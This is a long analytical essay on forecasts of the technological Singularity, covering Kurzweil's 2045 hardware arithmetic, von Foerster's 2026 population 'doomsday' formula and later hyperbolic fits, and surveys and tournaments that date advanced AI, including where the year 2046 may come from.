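| 2045 calculation, high starting point (AI Impacts) | 10⁶ in 13 years | 8 months |
| 2001 curve, 2032 to 2045 (Kurzweil) | about 10⁵ in 13 years | 9 months |
| Oral history (Computer History Museum) | 10⁹ in 25 years | 10 months |
| Measured since 2005 (Kurzweil) | about 10⁴ in 18 years | 16 months |

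The measured series ends with a 2023 Google AI chip. By then, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ computations per second. Letters from Prometheus checked this against Kurzweil's own table and found a shortfall of two orders of magnitude, putting the real figure near 10¹⁴. AI chips were the right test because for the years after 2000 Kurzweil counted neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones.

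If the computation that $1,000 buys started at 10¹⁴ in 2023 and doubled every sixteen months, it would reach about 5 × 10¹⁴ in 2026. AI chips sold that year would have to provide about two hundred times as much computation per dollar to be back on the 2001 curve. The same trend gives 10¹⁶ in 2032, a tenth of the calculation's starting figure, and 10¹⁹ in 2045. A trillion dollars would then buy 10²⁸, which is a hundred times the capacity of all human brains instead of a billion times. It would buy a billion times that capacity in about 2076.

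Kurzweil assumed that spending would stay at a trillion dollars a year from 2030 on, so higher spending could close part of the gap. Closing all seven missing powers of ten would take ten million trillion dollars a year, far more than the world economy produces. Letters from Prometheus expresses doubt that even 10¹⁹ is realistic and describes 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ as much more likely, which would mean that price-performance doubled only every three to seven years from now on. That would be a sharp break with the record since 2005, so 2076, the date Kurzweil's method gives with his latest measurement, is neither a best guess nor a worst case.

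One independent estimate supports Kurzweil's schedule. It comes from the same post and uses figures that Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published in 2011 for the world's total computing capacity. Capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007, so the doubling time fell from about sixteen months to twelve. Extending this acceleration to the mid-2040s gives roughly the 10³⁵ that Kurzweil needs. But total capacity also grows when people buy more computers, and the post's author questions whether one can infer much about 2045 from a trend between 1986 and 2007.

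### What happens if the numbers are wrong?

Kurzweil expected people to dispute his estimate of the brain, and argued in 2001 that even errors of several orders of magnitude "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years". He is right if growth follows his slope. Nine powers of ten in thirteen years is a factor of almost five each year, so raising the threshold fivefold delays the date by only about a year. Replacing the billion with a million moves the date from 2045 to about 2041, and replacing it with a trillion moves it to about 2049.

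The date is insensitive to estimates of the brain's power only because the curve is so steep. If price-performance doubles every sixteen months, a thousandfold difference in the estimate shifts the date by thirteen years instead of four, and the disagreements at the 1992 workshop about the brain's power matter again. For anyone who doubts 2045, the price of chips is therefore more worth examining than neurons.

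### Why a billion?

Because the curve is steep, changing the threshold moves the date less, but Kurzweil's choice of threshold still needs a justification. AI Impacts found no reason why the Singularity should come when a year's new hardware is a billion times as powerful as all human brains, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be profound and disruptive. It suggested that the figure might make sense as an upper bound, in which case something dramatic should have happened by 2045 and could happen a decade or more earlier.

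The figure of a billion may have come from simple arithmetic. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so once $1,000 buys the computing power of the human race, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. The threshold is therefore equivalent to "one human race for $1,000", which was already on the list of milestones in the 2001 essay. It is easy to picture, but there is no obvious reason why the world should change at that price rather than at $10,000 or $10.

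AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compares one year's hardware production with the total stock of human brains, when he should use the total stock of hardware. It considered this a minor gap, and at his growth rate it is. If output multiplies by five every year, all earlier production adds up to only a quarter of the current year's, and counting it would bring the date forward by less than two months. With output doubling every sixteen months and no hardware discarded, the full stock would be about two and a half times the year's output, and using that stock would bring the date forward by just under two years.

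A third gap is in Kurzweil's argument that machine intelligence would be better than ours because machines are accurate and can always run at peak capacity. AI Impacts replied that having some advantages isn't the same as being better overall. A pocket calculator has both of these advantages over a mathematician but can't do most of a mathematician's work.

### Software and the date 2029

None of the five steps covers software, although Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Researchers would first slice and scan frozen brains, and by 2030 they would send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living ones. According to AI Impacts, he argued that this would happen in time because the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were growing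 about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data.

Kurzweil answered people who thought the brain too complicated to copy by arguing that its design has to fit into the genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, and he estimated that removing its many repetitions would compress it to 23 million, a fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. The finished brain contains far more information because the genome specifies a process that wires up brain regions partly at random, after which experience strengthens some connections and eliminates others.

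The genome argument is good against the claim that the brain is infinitely complex, but it is a weak guide to dates, because a program's length is a poor measure of how long it takes to understand. Scans that double in resolution every year don't guarantee that understanding doubles too. AI Impacts observed that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so nobody can tell from his argument whether the software would arrive on time. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen was among those who disputed this part of the forecast.

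AI developers then built language models by a different method. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits many-layered neural networks, which resemble brains only roughly and became practical in the mid-2010s, once computing was cheap enough. He says a key advantage of this approach is that it "allows you to solve problems without understanding them". Neural networks are a better argument than brain scanning for his general view that cheap hardware leads to intelligence, but relying on them means abandoning the timetable of scans and brain models that was supposed to connect the hardware to a date.

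Kurzweil's other date, 2029, is for a single machine that matches a person. He first gave it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). His criterion is passing a valid Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and with people and can't tell which is which. He has a bet on the date, with stricter rules than most versions of the test. This forecast required the computing power of only one brain. In the 2001 essay, he expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010 and personal computers by about 2020, or by 2023 in the essay's more exact list of dates. That leaves six to nine years for the software. AI Impacts found that the 2029 date seemed to have the same justification as 2045, so it has the same gap about how fast software improves.

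Two years after publishing his 2029 forecast, he still accepted a thirty-year range. In the essay reprinted in *celebrating*, he recalled that his book of the 1980s had put human-level machines between 2020 and 2050, and said he "basically" had not changed his view.

The sixteen years between 2029 and 2045 are odd if one accepts Good's argument. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that once a computer reaches human-level intelligence "it will necessarily soar past it". Yet his hardware curve has no upward bend soon after 2029, when one might expect it because machines start to help design the chips. His model already includes the feedback from better computers to better computer design, and keeps it at the same strength before and after machines can think.

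### Did he keep both dates in 2024?

Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* that his 2029 prediction "has been consistent" since 1999, and that long-term trends still point to the Singularity at around 2045. *The Prophet*, a review in The New Republic, describes him as even more confident than before. The publisher's description on the jacket has AI becoming "superintelligent" during the 2030s. This doesn't change his forecast for the Singularity, a word he reserves for the merger of people with machines, but readers who equate the Singularity with superintelligence could conclude that he had brought the date forward by about a decade.

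Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 but reduced the size of the change he forecast for it. He used to say that by then people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI, as Becker quotes him in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his 2024 book, the figure is "many millions-fold", which could be up to a few hundred times less, depending on how many millions he means. On the original slope, needing a hundred times less would have brought the date forward by almost three years. But computing has been getting cheaper more slowly than planned, which should have pushed the date back by decades.

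The book also ties the Singularity more closely to a particular technology. Kurzweil now defines it as the event in which people expand their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". According to Letters from Prometheus, this would require a brain-computer link with millions of channels. The 2005 calculation can't predict when such a link would be built, because it includes nothing about surgery, implants or nanotechnology. The computers produced in a year could reach a combined 10³⁵ computations per second without any of them being connected to a brain.

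Kurzweil's two books are also inconsistent about when the Singularity starts. In the 2005 book, it begins with the fifth of his six epochs. In the 2024 book, he writes that passing the Turing test, which he expects in 2029, "will bring us to the Fifth Epoch". Together, these statements would put the start of the Singularity in 2029 and make 2045, his most famous date, a point somewhere within it, which fits his idea of the Singularity as a period.

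## Can a growth curve give a date for the Singularity?

Kurzweil had to choose a threshold to get 2045, because his curve stays finite forever. Other forecasters have avoided that choice by fitting a curve that goes to infinity on a definite day, so the date follows from the data. The oldest and most famous of these dates, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed, so we can see how such a forecast fails.

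### How a curve reaches infinity

An exponential never reaches infinity because every doubling takes equally long. At 2% a year, for example, each one takes 35 years.

Now let the growth rate of a quantity x rise as x gets bigger. The simplest rule is

dx/dt = a · x^(1+e)

where a is a constant and e is some number above zero. (If e is zero, this is exponential growth again.) Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives

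x^(−e) = e · a · (T − t)

where T is a constant fixed by the starting value. Solving for x gives

x = C / (T − t)^(1/e)

with C another constant. As the time t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and x passes every finite value. This happens for any positive e, however small.

When e is 1, the curve is an ordinary hyperbola, and each doubling takes half the remaining time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion.

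The same algebra gives the time remaining until T, which is 1 divided by the product of e and the current growth rate. For something growing at 3% a year, T is 33 years away if e is 1, 67 years away if e is 0.5, and 333 years away if e is 0.1. So the date depends heavily on e, and nobody can measure e from today's growth. Forecasters have to infer it from how the growth rate changed in the past, which for world population means relying on estimates for centuries when there were few censuses.

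### Friday 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, applied this rule to human population in a *Science* paper with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. In effect, the whole species plays a single game against nature, and a bigger population plays it better, so more people would mean better technology and faster growth.

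They collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and found that this formula fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. An exponent of 0.99 means that e is about 1.01, so the growth rate had been almost exactly proportional to the population. The formula gives 2.79 billion people for 1960, when the actual population was about 3 billion. For 2016 it gives 16.9 billion, more than twice the actual population of roughly 7.5 billion.

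The exact day was at least partly a joke. The paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way, which runs from 2021 to 2032, and two decimal places of a year narrow a date only to about four days. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and that drafts of the paper had humanity "choke" to death, where the final version has "squeezed". Von Foerster kept up the pretence. When *Science* sent him a letter about the paper, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was also a joke.

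He defended the mathematics seriously, though, and some of the defence was weak. The paper claims that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures measure accuracy against 2026, the paper's own fitted date, so they show only that the answer settles down as more data come in, not that it is right.

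Demographers objected that the population can't double in less than the nine months a baby needs to develop, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Under the formula, doubling takes about half the time left until the population becomes infinite, so it would take less than nine months from May 2025, with some 120 billion people alive. It was therefore clear in advance that the curve would fail before 2026, but not how long before.

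### When the trend broke

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which world population passed each billion. The table compares the formula with some of these dates, the 2016 figure, and the United Nations estimate for 2024 that IBTimes UK reports.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
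| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2016 | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For three decades the world had more people than the "doomsday" curve predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In an article republished as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), MacEachern says the population fell behind the curve around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, says it was still ahead in 1994. The population was so close to the curve in those years that the disagreement hardly matters.

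The trend had broken long before. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK, when the paper was three years old. The formula gives about 1.6% for that year. Because the population was growing faster than the curve, it built up a lead that hid the slowdown that followed. From 1960 to 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year and the curve by 1.7%. From 1974 to 1987 the population grew by 1.7% a year and the curve by 2.2%. In 1987 the population total still fit the formula well, even though the growth rate already showed that the formula was failing. A forecast like this depends entirely on growth accelerating, so the growth rate is a better test of it than the total.

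On 13 November 2026, the forecast date, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news article. The margin of error does not account for the gap, since moving the date to 2032 and keeping the other constants the same still gives about 33 billion people in November 2026. In the 24ur article, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen remarks that von Foerster's picture was correct just at the moment when it stopped being correct. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), which summarises an Ars Technica piece on the date's passing, makes the common mistake of describing the model as exponential. An exponential model would not have given a date.

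The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. He thinks the mathematics was sound but that it was a mistake to treat the demographic conditions of one period as permanent, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports. For example, he says, an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

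### Why did people leave the curve?

Von Foerster's coalitions were a loose idea. The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a better mechanism in 1993, which Johansen and Sornette set out in three steps:

1. Output per person stays at subsistence level, because any extra food soon feeds extra people.
2. Total output depends on the number of workers and on the technology they use.
3. New technology appears at a rate proportional to the number of people and to the technology that already exists.

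Together, these make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size, which is the case where e is 1. The model also fits a fact that the curve alone doesn't cover, which is that technology advanced faster in the places with more people when the continents were cut off from one another. Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

The first step failed because people had fewer children as they became richer, better educated and more urban, and as contraception spread. Extra output therefore stopped leading to extra people. The birth rate today is slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster had recommended halving it, with what he called a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady. He expected this to take a deliberate and extraordinarily difficult effort, but families mostly did it without an overall plan.

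### Later fits and their dates

The physicists Johansen and Sornette thought the acceleration too striking to dismiss. They used population figures up to 1998, estimates of world output, and share indices, including a reconstruction of the Dow Jones back to 1790. Fitting a plain power law (the kind of curve derived above, with a constant added) gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index. They considered these dates unreliable because many different curves fit such data almost equally well.

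They then added oscillations that get faster as the critical date approaches, a pattern that physicists have reported in materials about to fracture. This cut the error of the population fit to about a quarter and moved the date to 2056, although a second solution gave 2079. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the population data, adding or removing a few points at either end. All but the version that stopped in 1970 roughly agreed, and the result was 2052, give or take ten years. A still more elaborate formula gave 2053 for the Dow.

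The ten-year margin measures how far the date moves when a few data points are added or removed, but it doesn't account for the chance that the formula is wrong. Adding the oscillations moved the date by 22 years, more than twice that margin. The new formula also fits seven adjustable constants to a short series of population estimates, and extra constants nearly always reduce the error. *End of the world in 2026*, a page with an interactive version of von Foerster's model, also suggests that the data constrain the date only loosely. When more recent population figures are included, a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

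Johansen and Sornette made one forecast that people could check early. Their curve put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt". The index reached both of the lower levels late, first closing above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and the delay was longer for the second.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, over some twelve thousand years. The model is stochastic, meaning that it adds random shocks to the growth rule. If a plague kills a third of the population, the loss carries forward into later years, which is closer to how history works than von Foerster's method, where the plague is a single point below the line and the next point can return to it. Roodman's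 model gives a range of dates, and people usually quote the median as about 2047. That date is for infinite economic output, not for any particular machine. When the research institute Epoch AI compared forecasts of advanced AI, it described Roodman's work as influential but left it out because it contained no explicit forecast.

A third approach uses lists of events instead of a measured quantity. If the gaps between major turning points shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite total, so the turning points converge on a date. The Australian economist Graeme Snooks and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov each described the history of life and civilisation this way. Andrey Korotayev later fitted a hyperbola to Panov's list and got a date around 2027, or about 2029 with a similar list from Kurzweil's book.

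These lists are the weakest evidence of the three, because the result depends on what the compiler counts as a turning point. People know recent history in more detail than ancient history, so the events on almost any list crowd together towards the time of writing. Johansen and Sornette report an example by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou, who dated the main economic crises of Western civilisation from 6500 BCE to 1975. They found that the gaps between crises shrank by a factor of 1.32 each time, converging on 2080, give or take 30 years, and the pattern appeared to have overwhelming statistical significance. But the last four gaps on their list are 55, 50, 55 and 40 years, and at a factor of 1.32 the fourth should have been about 24 years.

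### A Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen tried the method on AI itself in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. The piece is half a joke (he calls the project "unhinged"), but he is more candid about the fitting than most people who attempt it seriously. He took five measures: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; how much text a dollar buys from a model; the time between major model releases; the share of code that AI writes; and the number of new research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. He fitted a separate hyperbola to each measure and made all five share one date for the Singularity.

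When he looked for the date with the smallest total error, he always got the latest date he had allowed the program to try. A hyperbola that reaches infinity far in the future is almost a straight line today. Over five years of data, one that reaches infinity in 100 years differs from a straight line by about a quarter of one percent, and a straight line fits most noisy data well. The error therefore keeps shrinking as the date moves later, and the forecaster ends up reporting the edge of the search range as a finding.

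Pedersen therefore fitted each measure separately and tested whether some finite date fitted better than both earlier and later ones. Only the count of papers had such a date. Its curve reaches infinity in 2034, and without that count the date moves back to the edge of the range. A reader later found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and the date did not change, because the MMLU scores had never affected it.

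Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The claim about excitement is a fair reading of a count of papers, although one series out of five could curve upwards by chance, or because a word came into fashion. The claim about machines doesn't follow. MMLU is an exam with a maximum score of 100%, so its scores could never have shown growth towards infinity. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, not a constant rate. The measure of AI-written code had only two data points, which fit a hyperbola as well as they fit a straight line.

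### Can an infinity be a sign of something else?

The population fits correctly show that past growth was faster than exponential. Exponential growth would have kept the doubling time constant, but world population took more than 1,600 years to go from 300 million to 600 million, then 123 years to go from one billion to two, and 47 to go from two billion to four.

But growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any date. For example, the economist Robin Hanson, whose work Johansen and Sornette describe, fitted the history of world output with three successive exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson also plotted the same data against the time remaining until 2050 and got a reasonably straight line, as a hyperbola would give. Only the hyperbola gives a date for the Singularity, and two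 thousand years of acceleration can't settle which description is correct.

Johansen and Sornette treated the infinity in the growth curve as the mark of an abrupt change of regime, as when a material snaps, rather than as a literal prediction. Because friction and finite size round off the spike in real systems, they read the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as a sign that humanity was already entering the transition. They pointed out that 1970 was only about 80 years before their critical date, or 4% of the period they studied.

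This is partly right. A quantity that has been following a hyperbola and can't become infinite must leave the curve before T. But it can leave at any time before then, and population left some sixty years early. Measuring the miss in calendar years also makes it look smaller than it was. The population doubled fewer than four times from the year 0 to 1974. On the curve, infinitely many more doublings would have followed before T, but there has been just over one since 1974.

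The larger difficulty is that almost any outcome would fit their reading. Continued acceleration would have supported the critical date, and they count deceleration as support too. The infinity also doesn't show what kind of regime comes next. The possibilities they list include a severe recession, a balanced economy built on knowledge, and the settlement of other planets. Slower growth followed von Foerster's curve, the opposite of what Singularitarians expect.

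Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, gives a reason for not discarding the curve altogether. Before 1960, more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people. When population growth slowed, that loop broke, and the singularity it was heading for was "cancelled". Industry could turn money into machines but was much worse at turning it into researchers. AI might do that, and so restore the loop. The text of the essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) is labelled "very speculative" and credits most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano.

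If Alexander is right, hyperbolic growth could return, but the old dates would no longer apply. T depends on the growth rate when the loop closes and on e, the strength of the feedback. For an economy growing at 3% a year, T comes three centuries later if e is 0.1 than if e is 1. Population estimates for the Roman Empire can't be used to work out which value applies to machines that do research.

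## Where does the year 2046 come from, and what do forecasters say now?

There seems to be no founding text or argument for a Singularity in 2046, whereas Kurzweil argued for 2045 in a book and von Foerster derived 2026 from a formula. The year 2046 does appear in research on AI forecasting, but as the answer to a different question. People can also calculate it from better-known forecasts.

The year 2046 doesn't seem to be a regional tradition either. In Japan the familiar year is 2045. Matsuda (2014), in *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind*, calls it the "2045 problem" and credits the date to Kurzweil. According to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), far more people recognised the number 2045 than two years before. Chinese readers met the idea in early 2015, when a translation of an American blog post spread on the messaging service WeChat. Wang's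 rebuttal, *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory", 2015), traces the post's argument to Kurzweil. Russia had Itskov's 2045 Initiative. An obscure text that uses 2046 may still exist, especially in Chinese or Russian, but a group that had settled on that year would probably have left more traces.

### Kurzweil's date, one year late

The simplest explanation is that 2046 is a small error for Kurzweil's 2045, though it may not be an error at all. If his forecast allows for a Singularity as late as 31 December 2045, then 2046 is the first full year in which it should already have happened. The argument that AI Impacts reconstructed from his book also supports only the "mid 2040s", which includes 2046.

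Kurzweil's date of 2045 sometimes changes when other people repeat it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh correctly gives "around 2045" in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), but *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019) gives "about 2050". Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims the singularity will happen by 2045* (2017) has the right year in the headline, but the article gives "sometime in the next 30 years", which runs to 2047. Even the careful summary by AI Impacts at one point puts the decisive events in "the 1940s", an obvious typo.

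None of these versions gives 2046, though. The drift to 2050 suggests that people who half remember a date tend to replace it with a rounder one, and 2046 is less round than 2045. A one-year slip could easily explain why one person says 2046, but it is a poor explanation for many people saying it.

### Twenty years from 2026

A second way to arrive at 2046 is to count 20 years from the wrong starting year. In July 2025, *Popular Mechanics* published an article about Kurzweil titled *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (Orf, 2025). Counting from 2025 gives 2045, Kurzweil's predicted year, but a reader who finds the headline in 2026 and counts from then gets 2046.

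The magazine's count later fell from 20 years to 19. In November 2026, a Croatian newspaper reprinted a *Popular Mechanics* piece by Orf (2026) as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("Humans will reach the Singularity within 19 years"), which again gives 2045. Copies of the older headline are still online and have not been updated. The article's other numbers are less reliable. According to the article, Kurzweil expects human-level AI from a machine that performs a trillion operations a second, about 20,000 times less than his 2001 estimate for one brain.

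Other people say "twenty years" without having a particular year in mind. In October 2026, the Australian economist John Quiggin reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in a post called *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The subtitle refers to the old joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. Taken literally it means 2046, but the same words written a year later would mean 2047.

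A round interval can turn into an exact-looking date, as happened with 2047. In 2017 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, predicted that within thirty years a single computer chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000. Thirty years from 2017 is 2047, and the same speech a year earlier would have given 2046. 24sata's *Jezivo proročanstvo umjetne inteligencije*, a Croatian news article based on a New York Post story, credits Son with popularising 2047 and presents it as the year of the Singularity.

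The best explanation for why someone would say 2046 in 2026 in particular is that they are counting twenty years ahead. If so, people should soon start saying 2047 instead.

### The tournament that did produce 2046

Only one of the candidate sources contains 2046 as a published forecast. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports the AI results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). FRI, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the tournament in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophic risks and related subjects. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics.

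One question asked for the date of "advanced AI", which the institute defined as the first single system, publicly known, that could do all of the following:

1. reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out;
2. answer questions well across many fields of expertise;
3. solve programming problems at the level of a job interview;
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

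The experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. Both groups were very unsure. The typical expert saw a 5% chance that the system would exist before 2029 and a 5% chance that it would not exist until after 2097. The corresponding range for superforecasters was 2035 to 2120.

The experts' figure of 2046 comes from only 23 or 24 of the 89 experts, and those who answered included specialists in nuclear and biological risks. The nine AI specialists among them also had a median of 2046, but their answers are already counted in the larger group's figure, so they don't support it independently. The median of nine answers is the fifth in order, so one or two people changing their minds could have moved it. Despite discussion, the spread of the nine specialists' dates grew by about 35% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by about 38%.

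The experts' other answers show that they did not expect the Singularity, or even AGI, by 2046. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. The median answer was 25% among 59 experts and 20% among the 23 AI specialists. As a group, they expected a machine that could pass the four tests by 2046 but thought AGI was unlikely even by 2070.

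The forecasts are also old. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The XPT could be the source of a Singularity in 2046 only if someone had relabeled its "advanced AI" as the Singularity. Nobody is known to have done this with the XPT figure, but writers often do it with similar ones. The 24sata article supports its "year of the Singularity" with a survey of AI researchers that asked about something else. *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human* (Hurt, 2022), in *Discover* magazine, cites surveys of AI experts for the claim that an "AI singularity" is a real possibility. A page by the technology analyst Cem Dilmegani, updated in November 2026, labels a chart of AGI forecasts "the anticipated year of the singularity".

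### Thirty years from 2016

The remaining candidate is a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues. Respondents estimated when there would be an even chance of HLMI (machines better and cheaper than people at every task). Those from Asia put this about 30 years away and those from North America about 74, which gives 2046 and 2090.

Adding the Asian respondents' figure to the survey year gives 2046, but they are only one subgroup, and the forecast for all respondents together was 2061. A large survey has many subgroups, by region, career stage and field, and someone who searches through them will find almost any year within a few decades of the average.

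The difference between the regions is real, though. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found it again in 2022 and 2023. In all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

### From HLMI to a Singularity

Newspapers cite the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, for a Singularity in 2047. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it. A war that stopped research, or a law against using the machines, would therefore not count against the forecast.

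The survey also asked how soon after HLMI there would be AI vastly better than humans at all professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. If HLMI came in 2047, that would mean 10% by 2049 and 60% by 2077, and a straight line between them reaches 50% in about 2071. This is only a rough estimate from two answers, but it puts a Singularity in Good's sense more than twenty years after the date in the headlines.

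Respondents were also divided on the mechanism. The survey described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and, in less than five years, makes technological progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent thought the argument for this loop had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The AI researchers' date for HLMI has since moved to before 2046. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

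FRI's newer panel is more cautious. In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The forecasts use a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Both dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability for that was 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance that it doesn't. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in a later year.

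Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expect much earlier dates. In July 2026 they forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. Each question sets specific tests. The second is closest to the XPT question, but it is harder and includes a robotics test in which the machine must assemble a model car from written instructions. Hadshar places the XPT definition between the two Metaculus definitions in difficulty. If that is right, the Metaculus forecasts imply that a system meeting the XPT definition will arrive between 2028 and 2032, at least fourteen years before 2046.

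The Metaculus forecast for the weaker system was 2028 both in October 2022, when the XPT closed, and in July 2026. Over the same period, the forecast for the stronger system moved from 2040 to 2032. Some XPT participants thought Metaculus forecasts about AI were biased towards early dates, which is a reason not to use them to correct other forecasts.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, comes closest to dating an actual Singularity. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, puts dates on Good's intelligence explosion. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows around the end of that year.

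The group later explained that 2027, the year in the title, had been its single most likely year, and that its members' median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 7% to 2031, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2031, the year when the chances first add up to more than half. Surveys report medians, so comparing them with 2027 makes the disagreement look a few years larger than it is.

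| Forecast | Event | Date | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT experts, 2022 | AI that passes the four tests | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI that passes the four tests | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| AI researchers, published 2026 | HLMI | 2042 | if science continues undisrupted |
| FRI experts, 2026 | AGI | 2050 | if AGI comes before 2100 |
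| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | AGI | 2047 | if AGI comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | 2028 | specific tests |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | 2032 | specific tests, including robotics |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | superintelligence | 2027 | most likely year, not the median |

The year 2046 is close to several of these dates, but that is weak support for it because the forecasts are scattered from 2027 to 2060, and nearly any year in between is close to one of them.

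### Why are the dates decades apart?

Disagreement about how fast AI is improving explains some of the spread. But some of the surveys changed one thing at a time, and their results show that much of the spread has other causes.

The wording of the question alone can move the forecast date by 17 years. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues split the respondents at random. Half gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which HLMI would reach certain probabilities. Both formats describe the same belief, but the first group's answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2057, and the second group's by 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

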